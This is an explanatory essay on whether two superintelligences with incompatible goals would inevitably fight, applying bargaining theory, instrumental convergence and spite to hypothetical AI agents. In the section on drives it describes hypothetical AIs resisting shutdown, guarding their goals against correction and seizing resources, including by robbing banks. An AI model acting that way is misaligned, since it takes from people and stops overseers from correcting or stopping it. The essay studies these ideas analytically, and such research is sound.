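# Do Irreconcilable Goals Make Two Superintelligences Existential Threats to Each Other?

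## The claim that incompatible goals make two superintelligences mortal enemies

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including strategy. None exists today. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts that such systems would probably follow soon after the first AI with human-level generality, and that they would very likely pursue goals. Most writing on the danger is about one such system facing humanity. But several companies are competing to build advanced AI, so two superintelligences with incompatible goals might appear at about the same time. Some writers hold that each would then have to treat the other as a mortal threat, and that they would fight until only one remained.

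The plainest version of this claim comes from an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. In its example, one AI wants to turn as much of the universe as possible into paperclips, and another wants to turn it into pencils. The essay concludes that the two cannot coexist, because the same atoms cannot become both, and that one AI must perish. By the same reasoning, an AI that values blue paperclips and its updated version that values red ones would also be enemies. The argument assumes that both AIs are single-minded maximisers, meaning that they pursue one fixed goal whatever the consequences. The essay takes this assumption from other people's arguments about AI risk without endorsing it. Its conclusion therefore depends on whether real AIs will be single-minded maximisers, and it is also open to question whether the conclusion follows even if they are.

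The 2025 essay "The Silent War" goes further. Its pseudonymous author, A. Nobody, calls war between AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AIs at least as versatile as humans) a near certainty, and expects it to end so fast that human researchers would notice only an advanced AI failing for no visible reason. A. Nobody grants that AGIs might form alliances, especially where their goals do not directly conflict, but dismisses these alliances because any member could betray the rest and a single hostile AGI would push all the others to strike first. Unlike the paperclip argument, this one depends almost entirely on distrust and very little on incompatible goals. In a later version, A. Nobody traces the war to "AGI hunters", AIs that people build to destroy other AIs, so the hostility is there by human design. Both versions also describe the whole subject as speculation, which is hard to reconcile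 with calling war a "near certainty".

### Four steps from clashing goals to war

The argument from goals to war runs through four steps, and a person can accept the early ones while rejecting the later ones.

1. Incompatibility: the two goals cannot both succeed fully.
2. Loss: if one agent prevails, the other agent's goal fails.
3. Threat: each agent therefore sees the other as an existential threat.
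4. Attack: each agent therefore has reason to attack.

Whether two goals are incompatible is mostly a question of logic and physics once the goals are specified. Loss depends on what "prevail" means and on how much an agent values a partial result, and bargaining theory is most useful here. Experiments with artificial agents and the behaviour of competing programs already in use bear on threat and attack. They can show whether agents with clashing aims turn on each other, although these agents are far weaker than a superintelligence. Disputes among people and states over claims that neither side will give up bear mainly on attack. Scenarios and expert judgement bear on whether two superintelligences of comparable strength would ever face each other, which the argument assumes.

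### Why most goals lead to a contest over resources

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Economists describe such wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) gave a reason to expect advanced AIs to approach this pattern. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will burn fuel driving in circles and never end up better off by its own standards. Competitors can also exploit such circular preferences for profit, so a system able to redesign itself would have reason to remove them.

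The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that two very intelligent agents need not agree on what is worth wanting. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on Boracay. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, so the thesis could still be true even if there are moral truths that a fully rational being would grasp. If he is right, two agents' goals can still conflict however intelligent the agents become.

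Agents whose goals have nothing in common may still need the same means to achieve them. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used "drives" to mean tendencies that advanced AIs of any design would show unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot has reason to acquire money, which buys chess books and tutors, and computing power, which improves its play, by robbing banks if necessary. It has reason to resist anyone who tries to unplug it, because it could then win no more games. It also has reason to protect its utility function, because if its owners made it care about checkers too, it would play less chess, which is a loss by its present standards.

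Even an agent with a modest goal can have a use for vast resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could keep using resources to check the count and then to verify its checks, as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything it cared about. An agent that cared only about its home planet could likewise use the rest of the cosmos for defences and computers. The condition about sacrifice matters a good deal when the resources belong to someone who can fight back, because trying to take them could endanger what the agent cares about.

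Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model this reasoning mathematically. They divide the universe into regions and let the agent's total utility be the sum of the values it assigns to the state of each region. Every optimal plan interferes with a given region if two conditions hold. Resources from the region must let the agent improve on its best result elsewhere by more than the largest difference the region's own state could make to its utility, and taking them must yield at least as many resources as it uses up. In their toy example, the agent burns bits of information for energy, which it uses to switch other bits from 0 to 1. If there are enough zeros elsewhere, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it is indifferent to.

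That argument supports expecting a contest over resources much better than it supports expecting a fight. In the same model, agents trade and cooperate as long as this brings in more than force does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are pessimistic about humans because a superintelligence might be strong enough to take everything from them with little effort. Taking everything from a second superintelligence of similar strength would be much harder. The model also has only one decision-maker. It covers a world with other agents only if the first agent can predict how they will respond, and how a second superintelligence would respond is the question in dispute. Bostrom adds a similar caution to his own thesis, saying that other powerful superintelligences complicate the reasons for acquiring resources in ways that nobody fully understands.

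How far the drives extend is also in some doubt. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what an agent would tend to choose if its basic desires were random. He finds a bias towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom's thesis predicts, and another towards choices that leave less to chance. He would not say that the agent is more likely than not to pursue survival or resources. One critic has replied that his models contain no action that resembles gathering resources now for use later. If correct, this weakens his doubts about survival and resources more than it weakens his evidence for the two biases. If the preference for leaving less to chance carries over to two agents at all, it counts against both going to war and leaving a rival alone, since both are gambles.

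### Opposed, rival and unrelated goals

The differences between goals are easier to see in an example where A, a paperclip maximiser, and B, a pencil maximiser, contest 100 units of resources. A would win a war with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. War destroys 20 units, and the winner takes the remaining 80. If each agent values every unit equally, war is worth an average of 0.6 × 80 = 48 units to A and 0.4 × 80 = 32 units to B.

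Two agents' goals are strictly opposed when, in every comparison of outcomes or gambles, whatever is better for one is worse for the other. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and an AI that wants as few as possible fit this definition. Their utility functions satisfy U_B = c − k × U_A, where c is any constant and k is any positive number.

A and B are not strictly opposed, because both lose when war destroys 20 units, and a peaceful division of 60 to 40 gives each of them more than it could expect from fighting. Their goals are rival, meaning that they need the same limited resources and more for one leaves less for the other. If the size of the pile were fixed, two agents who value every unit equally would behave as if strictly opposed, which is presumably why the Forum essay describes the contest between maximisers as zero-sum. That description is wrong when fighting wastes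 part of the pile, because the waste creates a bargaining range, a set of divisions that both prefer to war.

Goals are unrelated when two agents can pursue them without getting in each other's way. If A and B each needed only 30 of 100 units, 40 would be left over and neither would have to take from the other. The arguments about drives suggest that such pairs are rarer than they look, because spare resources are useful for checking, defence and further computation. Goals as different as calculating digits of pi and counting sand can become rival goals in this way, though it is much harder to see how they could become strictly opposed.

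The AGI hunter fits none of these descriptions neatly. It values destroying other AIs as an end in itself, which is a form of spite, and B could not persuade it to keep the peace by offering it any share of the 100 units. The prediction of war is far more plausible for such an agent, but that is because its builders gave it a desire to destroy other AIs, which a paperclip maximiser that wants B's atoms does not have.

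### What "non-negotiable" can mean

People who expect war tend to think of the goals as non-negotiable, and the word runs together some quite different properties.

An agent is likely to refuse to change its goal, because agents generally tend to protect their utility functions, but there are exceptions. Omohundro expects a defeated system to accept changes that preserve some of its original goals if the alternative is complete destruction. Bostrom notes that an agent might adopt keeping promises as a new final goal so that others would deal with it. Even if A never changes its goal and can't be persuaded to, it will still prefer 60 units' worth of paperclips to 48, so trade remains possible.

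A maximiser is also insatiable, since one more paperclip is always better. This does not make it turn down a good offer, but once A holds 60 units it still wants B's 40, so B has to ask what would stop A from coming back for them. That casts doubt on whether a settlement would last, whereas the argument from incompatible goals needs the stronger conclusion that no settlement is worth having.

Only an all-or-nothing goal leads directly to that conclusion, because a partial share is worth nothing to an agent with such a goal. The table shows, for several goals, how A would compare getting 60 units peacefully with going to war. The scale differs between rows, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

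| What A values | 60 units in peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit equally, without limit | 60 | 48 |
| Every unit, but each less than the one before (square root of the total) | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Completing a task that needs 40 units | 1 | 0.6 |
| Sole control of whatever resources exist | 0 | 0.6 |

A chooses the peaceful share in every row but the last. The Forum essay describes agents that belong in the top row but treats them as if they belonged in the bottom one. It starts from the true premise that paperclips and pencils cannot both fill the universe, and infers that one side gets everything and the other nothing. But a paperclip maximiser judges outcomes by the number of paperclips, and half a universe of them is an enormous number. An AI could have an all-or-nothing goal, and the orthogonality thesis implies that being intelligent would not make it give that goal up. But anyone who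 predicts war on these grounds has to give a reason to expect AIs to have all-or-nothing goals, since a paperclip maximiser does not have one.

### Threats to an agent and threats to its goal

"Existential threat" also has two meanings here. B may threaten A's existence or the supply of paperclips, and for a paperclip maximiser only the supply matters in the end. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that such a maximiser has an incentive to preserve itself, on the assumption that its destruction would leave the universe with fewer paperclips. Without that assumption, the incentive disappears. Bostrom likewise treats survival as a means for agents that don't value it for its own sake. He regards keeping the same goals as in a sense more fundamental than survival, because software can copy itself and move between machines.

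So A would accept its own shutdown if that led to more paperclips than war would. Suppose that B could guarantee to turn 50 units into paperclips once A was gone, while A would get an average of 48 from war. A should then take the deal and switch itself off, which we wouldn't expect a mortal enemy to do. The guarantee would be hard to arrange, since A would not be around to enforce it. It is just as possible for A to survive while its goal fails. B might leave A running indefinitely while taking all 100 units, or might rewrite A so that it wanted pencils.

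Goals alone also do not determine how large the threat is. Threat perception is an agent's estimate that another is both able and likely to do it serious harm, and rival goals supply at most a motive. If B's chance of winning a war were 1 per cent instead of 40 per cent, their goals would be just as incompatible, but A would have little to fear and B would have a great deal to fear. Even a serious threat does not by itself make attack the best response. A has reason to attack B only if attacking would produce more paperclips than any other way of dealing with B, and that depends on what the alternatives are worth and whether either side can rely on them.

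## When incompatible goals leave room for a bargain

Before attacking B, A has to compare war with the best deal that B would accept. Political scientists have studied the same comparison between states. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the puzzle that wars are destructive and yet keep happening. Fearon objects that a common explanation, that a state fights when it expects to gain more from war than from leaving things as they are, ignores bargaining. Both sides know beforehand that war will destroy something, so both could do better by agreeing on roughly what the war would have decided and keeping what it would have destroyed. Explaining a war between rational opponents therefore requires explaining what prevented that agreement.

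### How the cost of war creates a range of deals

Suppose A wins a war with probability *p* and the winner takes the whole stake, which has a value of 1. Let *x* be A's share in a peaceful deal, and let *a* and *b* be A's and B's losses from fighting, apart from the stake, measured on the same scale.

1. War is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 − *a* to A, which is *p* − *a*. A prefers any deal in which *x* is larger than that.
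2. War is worth 1 − *p* − *b* to B. B prefers any deal in which its own share, 1 − *x*, is larger than that, which means that *x* must be smaller than *p* + *b*.
3. Both therefore prefer any *x* between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to war.

These deals make up the bargaining range. It exists because both sides lose something by fighting, whatever each side wants the stake for. Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100, who can each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

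In the contest between the paperclip maximiser and the pencil maximiser, war is worth 48 units to A and 32 to B, so A can receive anything from 48 to 68 of the 100 units. That range is 20 units wide, exactly the amount that war would destroy. (The calculations about A and B are illustrations that follow from the stated assumptions, and none of the authors cited made them.)

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out what this means for the side that has to concede. Suppose that A starts with only 10 units and will attack unless it gets 48, so B has to hand over 38. A then has only what it would expect to have after a war, so B gets everything saved by not fighting and keeps 52 units instead of an expected 32. On these assumptions, B prefers conceding to fighting, however large the concession. One of the assumptions is that A will be satisfied afterwards, which B may have good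 reason to doubt.

The size of the range depends on how much harm war would do relative to the stake. Fearon points out that *a* and *b* reflect how much each side cares about winning as well as how much damage it expects, so a given amount of damage counts for less when the prize is larger. Between superintelligences, the prize could be most of the reachable universe, and the war would be over almost at once, according to A. Nobody. If war destroyed only 1 unit in 100, A would need at least 59.4 units and B at least 39.6, so A's share would have to fall between 59.4 and 60.4. A bargain would still exist, but a small disagreement about A's chance of winning would be enough to keep the two sides from seeing it.

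Even when a bargaining range exists, the weaker side may get little. If A were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, it would accept nothing less than the whole stake. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) includes a similar case in its model of bargaining between humans and an AI. When the AI loses nothing from conflict, its payoff if talks fail equals what it could achieve with all the resources and no human contribution. Humans could then keep a share only if they contributed at least as much to the AI's goal as their share took away from it. A superintelligence that had fallen far behind another might be in the same position as the humans, but two of similar strength would not be.

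### When an extra unit is worth less, or more

A and B have so far valued every unit equally. Fearon's result also covers risk-averse agents, which would rather have half of the stake for certain than an even chance of all or nothing. An agent is risk-averse if each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before.

Suppose that both agents value resources at the square root of the amount they hold. War is then worth about 5.4 to A, the same as 28.8 units held for certain, and B would settle for 12.8 units. A's share can now be anywhere from about 29 to 87 units, which is nearly three times as wide a range as before. Fearon notes that agents like these have a bargaining range even if war destroys nothing, because they dislike the gamble itself. If all 100 units were left for the winner, A's share could be anywhere from 36 to 84.

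One proposal for AI safety relies on this effect. *Risk-Averse AIs*, an essay by the research organisation Forethought, recommends that companies try to make their AIs risk-averse about resources. It favours constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that an agent's dislike of a given gamble stays the same however much it already owns. A misaligned AI with this attitude would cooperate, roughly, when it thought humans were more likely to pay it for cooperating than its rebellion was to succeed. An extreme case shows why. If A's value for *x* units were 1 − e^(−*x*/10), its first 10 units would give it 63 per cent of all the value it could ever get. War would be worth 0.6 to A, the same as about 9 units held for certain. If B had the same attitude, A's share in a bargain could be anything from about 9 to 95 units. Forethought adds that the argument fails for an AI powerful enough to be nearly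 certain of winning. That exception matters less between two superintelligences of similar strength, since neither could be nearly certain of winning.

Some agents might have the opposite attitude. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines an agent that believes the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. It would rather have an even chance of using all the matter for one enormous brain than be sure of half, because half the matter makes a brain with only a quarter of the value. If A and B both valued resources this way, war would be worth 0.6 × 80² = 3,840 to A, so A would need at least 62 units to accept peace. B would need 50.6. Those shares add up to more than 112 units, and only 100 are available, so no division would keep the peace. A more destructive war would bring the bargaining range back. If fighting destroyed 30 units instead of 20, A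 would need 54.2 and B 44.3, so both would accept a division that gave A between 54.2 and 55.7 units.

Fearon likens a leader with such preferences to a compulsive gambler, who keeps accepting bets until the state is gone. He doubts that there have been many such leaders, though Hitler may have been one. Tomasik also thinks such agents are rare, but he advises caution. Neither judgement is based on evidence about AI systems, and the gambler comparison may not apply well to them, because a leader who bets the state repeatedly will probably lose it eventually, whereas a superintelligence might face the decisive gamble only once.

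### Stakes that cannot be shared

Fearon's argument also assumes that the sides can divide the stake as finely as they like. Some disputes seem to allow only two outcomes, such as the quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian war. Fearon concedes that rational states could fight if none of the possible outcomes lies inside the bargaining range, but he doubts that this happens often. Most disputes involve several issues, so a side that gives way on one can be compensated on another. It can also take money, as France did when it sold Louisiana to the United States. The parties can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts among their families without an internal war.

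Powell goes further, arguing that a bargaining range always exists when fighting is costly, even if nobody can divide the prize. War is a kind of lottery that gives the prize to A with probability *p* and to B with probability 1 − *p*, but destroys a fraction *d* of it. War is therefore worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. A random draw with the same odds and no fighting is worth *p* and 1 − *p*, which is better for both. Powell compares this with going to arbitration when a court case would cost more and offer the same chance of winning. He credits Fearon with pointing out that the reasoning also applies to states that like risk. For the agents that value resources by the square of the amount, a 60:40 draw for the intact 100 units is worth 6,000 to A and 4,000 to B, while war is worth 3,840 and 2,560.

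The same approach works for most all-or-nothing goals. Suppose A and B each want sole control, shared control is worth nothing to either, and controlling more is better than controlling less. War is worth 48 to A and 32 to B, while a lottery that gives A a 60 per cent chance of sole control and B a 40 per cent chance is worth 60 and 40. Both would prefer any lottery that gives A between a 48 and a 68 per cent chance to war, so the bargaining range is now a range of probabilities. However, the loser may refuse to comply, which Powell regards as the real obstacle in disputes of this kind.

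The exception is an agent that wants sole control of whatever resources exist, however much a war destroys. It would have no reason to prefer a lottery at the same odds, because its chance of success would be no better than in a war. But if there were a 5 per cent chance that war would leave neither side in control, A's chance of success in a war would fall from 60 to 57 per cent and B's from 40 to 38 per cent, and both would again be better off with the lottery. So an all-or-nothing goal rules out a mutually better deal only if war also involves no loss the agent cares about.

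Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* defines a costly conflict as one in which everyone involved would have preferred some other outcome. Clifton holds that if rational agents fight because a stake is indivisible, the conflict isn't costly in this sense, since no deal would have suited both of them better. This differs from Powell's view mostly in whether a lottery is among the available outcomes. In a fuller list of causes, Clifton pairs indivisibility with an inability to randomise, which two superintelligences could presumably overcome.

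### Outcomes that serve both goals

Two agents can often do better than dividing the stake or the chance of getting it. Tomasik describes a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if that means removing most habitats. Each side has an even chance of winning total control of the future. Each values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so fighting is worth 50 to each. In the compromise, the welfarists remove the suffering animals that the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. They keep some of every species and add robot animals that cannot suffer. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this at 60. Dividing a fixed total of 100 could not give both sides that much, because giving one side 60 would leave the other with 40.

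Tomasik chose the figure of 60 for illustration. The gain arises because the two sides care most about different things, so each can give up what matters little to it and a lot to the other. *Moral Trade* describes the same kind of exchange between two people who keep their own views about what matters. Paul would not give up meat for the sake of animals, but he is glad to become a vegetarian if that makes Victoria donate several hundred dollars a year to fight poverty. Victoria would not otherwise give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty, but she is glad to donate if doing so roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes this kind of trade or compromise, combined with partial agreement about ethics, as the most likely route to a mostly great future.

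Maximisers could make such trades too. Suppose that half of the 100 units are iron and half are carbon. The paperclip maximiser gets full value from iron and half value from carbon, and the pencil maximiser the reverse. Owning everything would be worth 75 to either of them. War is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 75 = 36 to A and 24 to B. If they split both materials 60 to 40, in proportion to their strength, A gets 45 and B gets 30. If A takes all the iron and B takes all the carbon, each gets 50, so even the stronger side does better than it would under the proportional split.

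They would gain even more if some objects counted towards both goals. Suppose each of the original 100 identical units could become something worth 0.7 of a paperclip to A and 0.7 of a pencil to B. If they made only these, A would get the equivalent of 70 paperclips and B the equivalent of 70 pencils. Every division that they both prefer to war gives A at most 68 and B at most 52, so both would do better with the shared objects. A strict enough definition of either goal would rule such objects out. Knowledge is more promising, because a better power plant design helps to make both paperclips and pencils, and A can use it without leaving any less for B.

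### How spite narrows the range

So far, we have assumed that neither agent minds the other doing well. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic preference for frustrating what others want, at least under some conditions. A spiteful agent finds war less bad because it takes some satisfaction in its opponent's losses, and it finds victory more rewarding because the opponent ends up with less.

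Suppose that each agent values an outcome at its own holdings minus *s* times the other's. A deal that gives A *x* units is then worth *x* − *s*(100 − *x*) to A. War leaves A with 48 units on average and B with 32, so war is worth 48 − 32*s* to A. A therefore needs at least (48 + 68*s*)/(1 + *s*) units to accept a deal. By the same steps, B needs at least (32 + 52*s*)/(1 + *s*). Subtracting both minimums from the 100 units leaves a bargaining range 20(1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*) units wide.

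| Spite (*s*) | A needs at least | B needs at least | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 32 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 52 | 36 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 54.7 | 38.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 58 | 42 | 0 |
| 2 | 61.3 | 45.3 | None |

The range shrinks quickly at first. At *s* = 0.25, each agent cares four times as much about its own holdings as about the other's, yet the range is two-fifths narrower. At *s* = 1, the only division that neither side would reject is 58 to 42, and both are indifferent between that and war. If A is spiteful at *s* = 1 but B cares only about its own holdings, a range of 10 units remains, from 58 to 68.

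Spite can do harm without making a war any more destructive. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* warns that spite could keep well-behaved AIs from forming alliances that would deter badly behaved ones. Spite also makes it harder to allocate an indivisible prize. In *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025) study rules for giving an item to one of several agents who want to do well themselves and also, depending on their own payoff, to lower the payoffs of others. They look for rules that spite cannot disrupt, under which no agent loses by taking part or gains by lying. They prove that the only such rule that also treats all agents alike, or is efficient, never gives the item to anyone. Two agents drawing lots at odds they both already know have a simpler problem than an auctioneer does, so this result is a reason to worry about spite, but not proof that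 their lottery would fail.

### Why strictly opposed goals leave nothing to trade

At *s* = 1, A and B each want the largest possible lead over the other. Any increase in one's lead is an equal decrease in the other's, even when war destroys part of the pile, so their goals are strictly opposed.

An AI that maximises paperclips and one that minimises them have the same relationship. Suppose war would destroy 20 of 100 units of material. The maximiser would win with probability 0.6 and turn the remaining 80 units into 80 paperclips, while the minimiser would make none if it won. War then produces 48 paperclips on average. Any settlement with more than 48 is worse than war for the minimiser, and any with fewer is worse for the maximiser. The destruction of 20 units doesn't help them to agree, because the minimiser benefits when the maximiser has less material for paperclips.

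The same reasoning holds for any strictly opposed pair. If the maximiser prefers an outcome to war, then by definition the minimiser prefers war to that outcome. No outcome is better than war for both, so war between them cannot be costly to both in Clifton's sense. The claim that there is nothing to negotiate is exactly right only when goals are strictly opposed. Even then, the two sides don't both have a positive reason to fight, because a settlement that produced exactly 48 paperclips would be as good as war for each of them.

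Strict opposition also disappears as soon as the two agents share any other interest, however slight. Suppose the minimiser also has some use for raw materials, and each unit it controls is worth a tenth as much to it as preventing one paperclip. A war is now worth 0.6 × (−80) + 0.4 × 8 = −44.8 to the minimiser. It would accept a settlement with up to about 49.8 paperclips if it kept the rest of the material. The maximiser still needs at least 48, which leaves a range of about 1.8 units. The two agents could easily fail to agree on a settlement within such a narrow range, but one would leave them both better off than war.

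### How likely such preferences are

Any shared interest prevents strict opposition, so two AIs built by separate companies for separate purposes would be very unlikely to have strictly opposed goals by chance. Strict opposition would be more likely if something linked the two goals, for instance if people had built one AI specifically to defeat the other, as with A. Nobody's AGI hunters.

Clifton considers two kinds of agent for which conflict might not be costly. A purely spiteful agent acts as if its goal were to minimise another agent's utility. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement other than the one it prefers. Clifton calls both "prima facie quite unlikely" and treats them as extremes of a wider class of conflict-prone preferences, which includes milder spite and a taste for risk. This is a judgement, but it fits with how much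 each extreme requires. The milder versions are a more realistic worry because they narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes it easier for mistrust or poor information to cause a war.

Unforgivingness is dangerous mainly when both sides have it. If A insists on 60 units and B will take anything above 32, they settle without fighting and A gets its 60. If B instead insists on 45, their demands add up to 105 units, which is more than there is to divide, and both keep fighting even though many divisions would leave each of them with more. Competition will not necessarily eliminate such agents. Clifton cites a 2003 bargaining model by Abreu and Sethi in which a minority of them can persist in an evolving population, provided that being more rational carries some disadvantage.

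Training could also produce spite without anyone intending it. Clifton argues that if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can improve its chances of selection by accepting a loss that hurts its opponents more. The number of opponents makes a large difference. An agent that came to value its lead over a single rival would have *s* = 1, which closes the range. An agent that valued its lead over the average of nine rivals would have *s* = 1/9 towards each of them, and two such agents would still have a range 16 units wide. An AI trained on relative scores might not come to value its lead for its own sake, and whether it does could depend on the training method.

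Human data is another possible source of spite. Negotiators often wrongly assume that any gain for the other side is a loss for them, and Clifton suggests that an AI learning from their behaviour could mistake this error for spite. Macé and colleagues propose that developers avoid selecting agents on relative performance and filter out human feedback that might reward spite. They acknowledge that a less spiteful AI might be easier to exploit, but doubt that this outweighs the benefit, partly because other agents would have to notice the change before they could exploit it.

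## Why agents may fight although a bargain exists

Unless two agents are strictly opposed, very spiteful or fond of gambling, they will usually have some division or lottery that both prefer to war. If two superintelligences fought anyway, something must have kept them from finding such a bargain or from trusting it.

### Six causes of costly conflict

Clifton builds on Fearon's classification and lists six ways agents that maximise expected utility can end up in a costly conflict.

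| Cause | How it leads to conflict |
|---|---|
| Private information | One side doesn't know how strong or determined the other is, and the other can't or won't show it |
| Inability to commit | Both would gain from a promise that at least one of them would later break |
| Indivisible stake | Only a lottery would suit both, and they have no way to hold one |
| Settling on a bad equilibrium | Each attacks because it rightly expects the other to attack, though both would do better if neither did |
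| Miscoordination | Each holds out because it thinks the other will probably give way |
| Fear of punishment for cooperating | An agent refuses to cooperate because it suspects that the other treats cooperative opponents worse than hostile ones |

Clifton argues informally that the list is complete, apart from some implausible edge cases, and relies on a 2010 result by Kalai and colleagues about equilibria. In an equilibrium, each agent's strategy is the best reply to the other's. If agents have no private information, can make promises that depend on each other's promises, and can use a shared lottery, then any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself can be an equilibrium. So if every equilibrium involves conflict, one of those conditions must be missing, and the top three rows cover those cases. The bottom three rows cover agents that could have reached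 a peaceful equilibrium but didn't. Clifton considers a bad equilibrium unlikely and fear of punishment implausible, but takes miscoordination seriously, mainly because agents might bind themselves in advance to incompatible demands.

*Conflict*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, gives a shorter list of what might make AI agents fight: shifts in power, poor information and indivisible stakes. Neither list includes incompatible goals, which give two agents something to bargain over but don't explain why the bargaining fails.

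### Not knowing how strong the other side is

Suppose the stake is worth 1 and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A would win with probability 0.8 if B is weak and 0.4 if B is strong. B knows its own strength, but A thinks the two cases are equally likely. A weak B expects 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from war, so it would let A have up to 0.9. A strong B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it would let A have at most 0.5.

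If A demands 0.5, B accepts whether it is weak or strong. If A demands 0.9, a weak B accepts but a strong B fights, leaving A with 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The larger demand is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 to A on average, more than the 0.5 from the smaller demand, even though it leads to war half the time. Powell calls this a risk-return trade-off. If war comes, A expects 0.3 from it and B expects 0.5, so both would have preferred any peaceful split that gave A between 0.3 and 0.5.

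A would make the safe demand if it thought the chance that B was weak was below 1 in 3, or if war would do more than 0.2 in damage to each side. So the less damage war would do, the more willing A is to risk it.

B can't solve the problem just by telling A that it is strong. A weak B could make the same claim and would get 0.5 instead of 0.1 if A believed it, so A has no reason to believe B. This is why Fearon argues that ignorance alone doesn't explain war. Leaders could clear up honest misunderstandings by talking, but they often have an incentive to misrepresent their strength.

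Proof of B's strength would help more than talk. If B could prove its strength and always did so when it was strong, A would take a lack of proof as a sign of weakness and would know what to demand in either case. Clifton describes this "unravelling" argument and explains why it can fail. An agent may have no practical way to compute or demonstrate how well it would fight. Or the demonstration may reveal a secret weapon or a vulnerability, which could harm B more than a bad bargain would. Machines may have ways to prove some facts without revealing others that states lack, but Clifton doesn't assume that every AI would have them in time.

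Powell questions how much private information explains. Fighting reveals strength, so a war that began over a misjudgement should end once both sides have learned enough about each other. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Private information also does not explain the outbreak of the Second World War well. In 1939 Britain grew more confident about what Hitler wanted, and that made it more willing to fight him.

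The first of these reservations may matter less for superintelligences. The interstate wars of 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, which gave both sides time to learn and settle. The war in A. Nobody's scenario might take seconds, leaving a strong B no chance to show A its mistake before one of them was destroyed.

Private information also makes war partly a matter of luck. In the example, A makes the same demand whether B is weak or strong, so whether they fight depends on which B it faces. *War Is in the Error Term* argues more generally that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If that is right, even someone who knew both superintelligences' goals exactly could give only a probability of war.

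### The advantage of attacking first

Better information would not help if each side could gain by surprising the other. Let A win with probability *f* if it attacks first and with probability *s* if B does. The first-strike advantage is *f* − *s* for both sides. As before, *x* is A's share of a stake worth 1, and *a* and *b* are the two sides' costs.

1. A would get *f* − *a* by attacking first, so it keeps the peace only if *x* is at least that much.
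2. B would get 1 − *s* − *b* by attacking first, so it keeps the peace only if *x* is at most *s* + *b*.
3. Some value of *x* meets both conditions only if *f* − *a* is no larger than *s* + *b*, which means that *f* − *s* is no larger than *a* + *b*.

If the first-strike advantage is larger than the sum of both sides' costs, no division gives both of them a reason to hold back.

In the contest between the paperclip maximiser and the pencil maximiser, war destroys 20 of the 100 units. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first and 0.5 if B did. Attacking first is then worth 0.7 × 80 = 56 units to A and 0.5 × 80 = 40 to B, so a bargain must give A between 56 and 60 units. If A's probability of winning were 0.6 whoever attacked first, the range would be 48 to 68. If the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.4, A would need 64 units and B would need 48, a total of 112, so no bargain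 could satisfy both. This happens whenever the gap between A's two probabilities exceeds 25 percentage points. If war destroyed only 1 of the 100 units, the limit would be about 1 percentage point.

Powell points out that a bargain still exists in such cases. Suppose the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, and that A would win with probability 0.6 if both attacked at once. That war would be worth 48 units to A and 32 to B, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave A 60 and B 40. But A could gain 4 units by attacking first, and B could gain 8. Each would promise not to attack if it could rely on the other's promise, so this is a commitment problem. Powell explains that it resembles a sudden shift in power because an agent that doesn't strike now lets the advantage pass to its opponent (summarised in Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007).

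Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to remove the bargaining range between states. According to the course notes *Chapter 3 Bargaining (Week 3 & 4)*, he suspects that they do harm mainly by narrowing the range. When the range is narrow, a small misjudgment can prevent a deal. For example, if the range were only 56 to 60 units and A overestimated its chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points, A would reject every offer B was willing to make.

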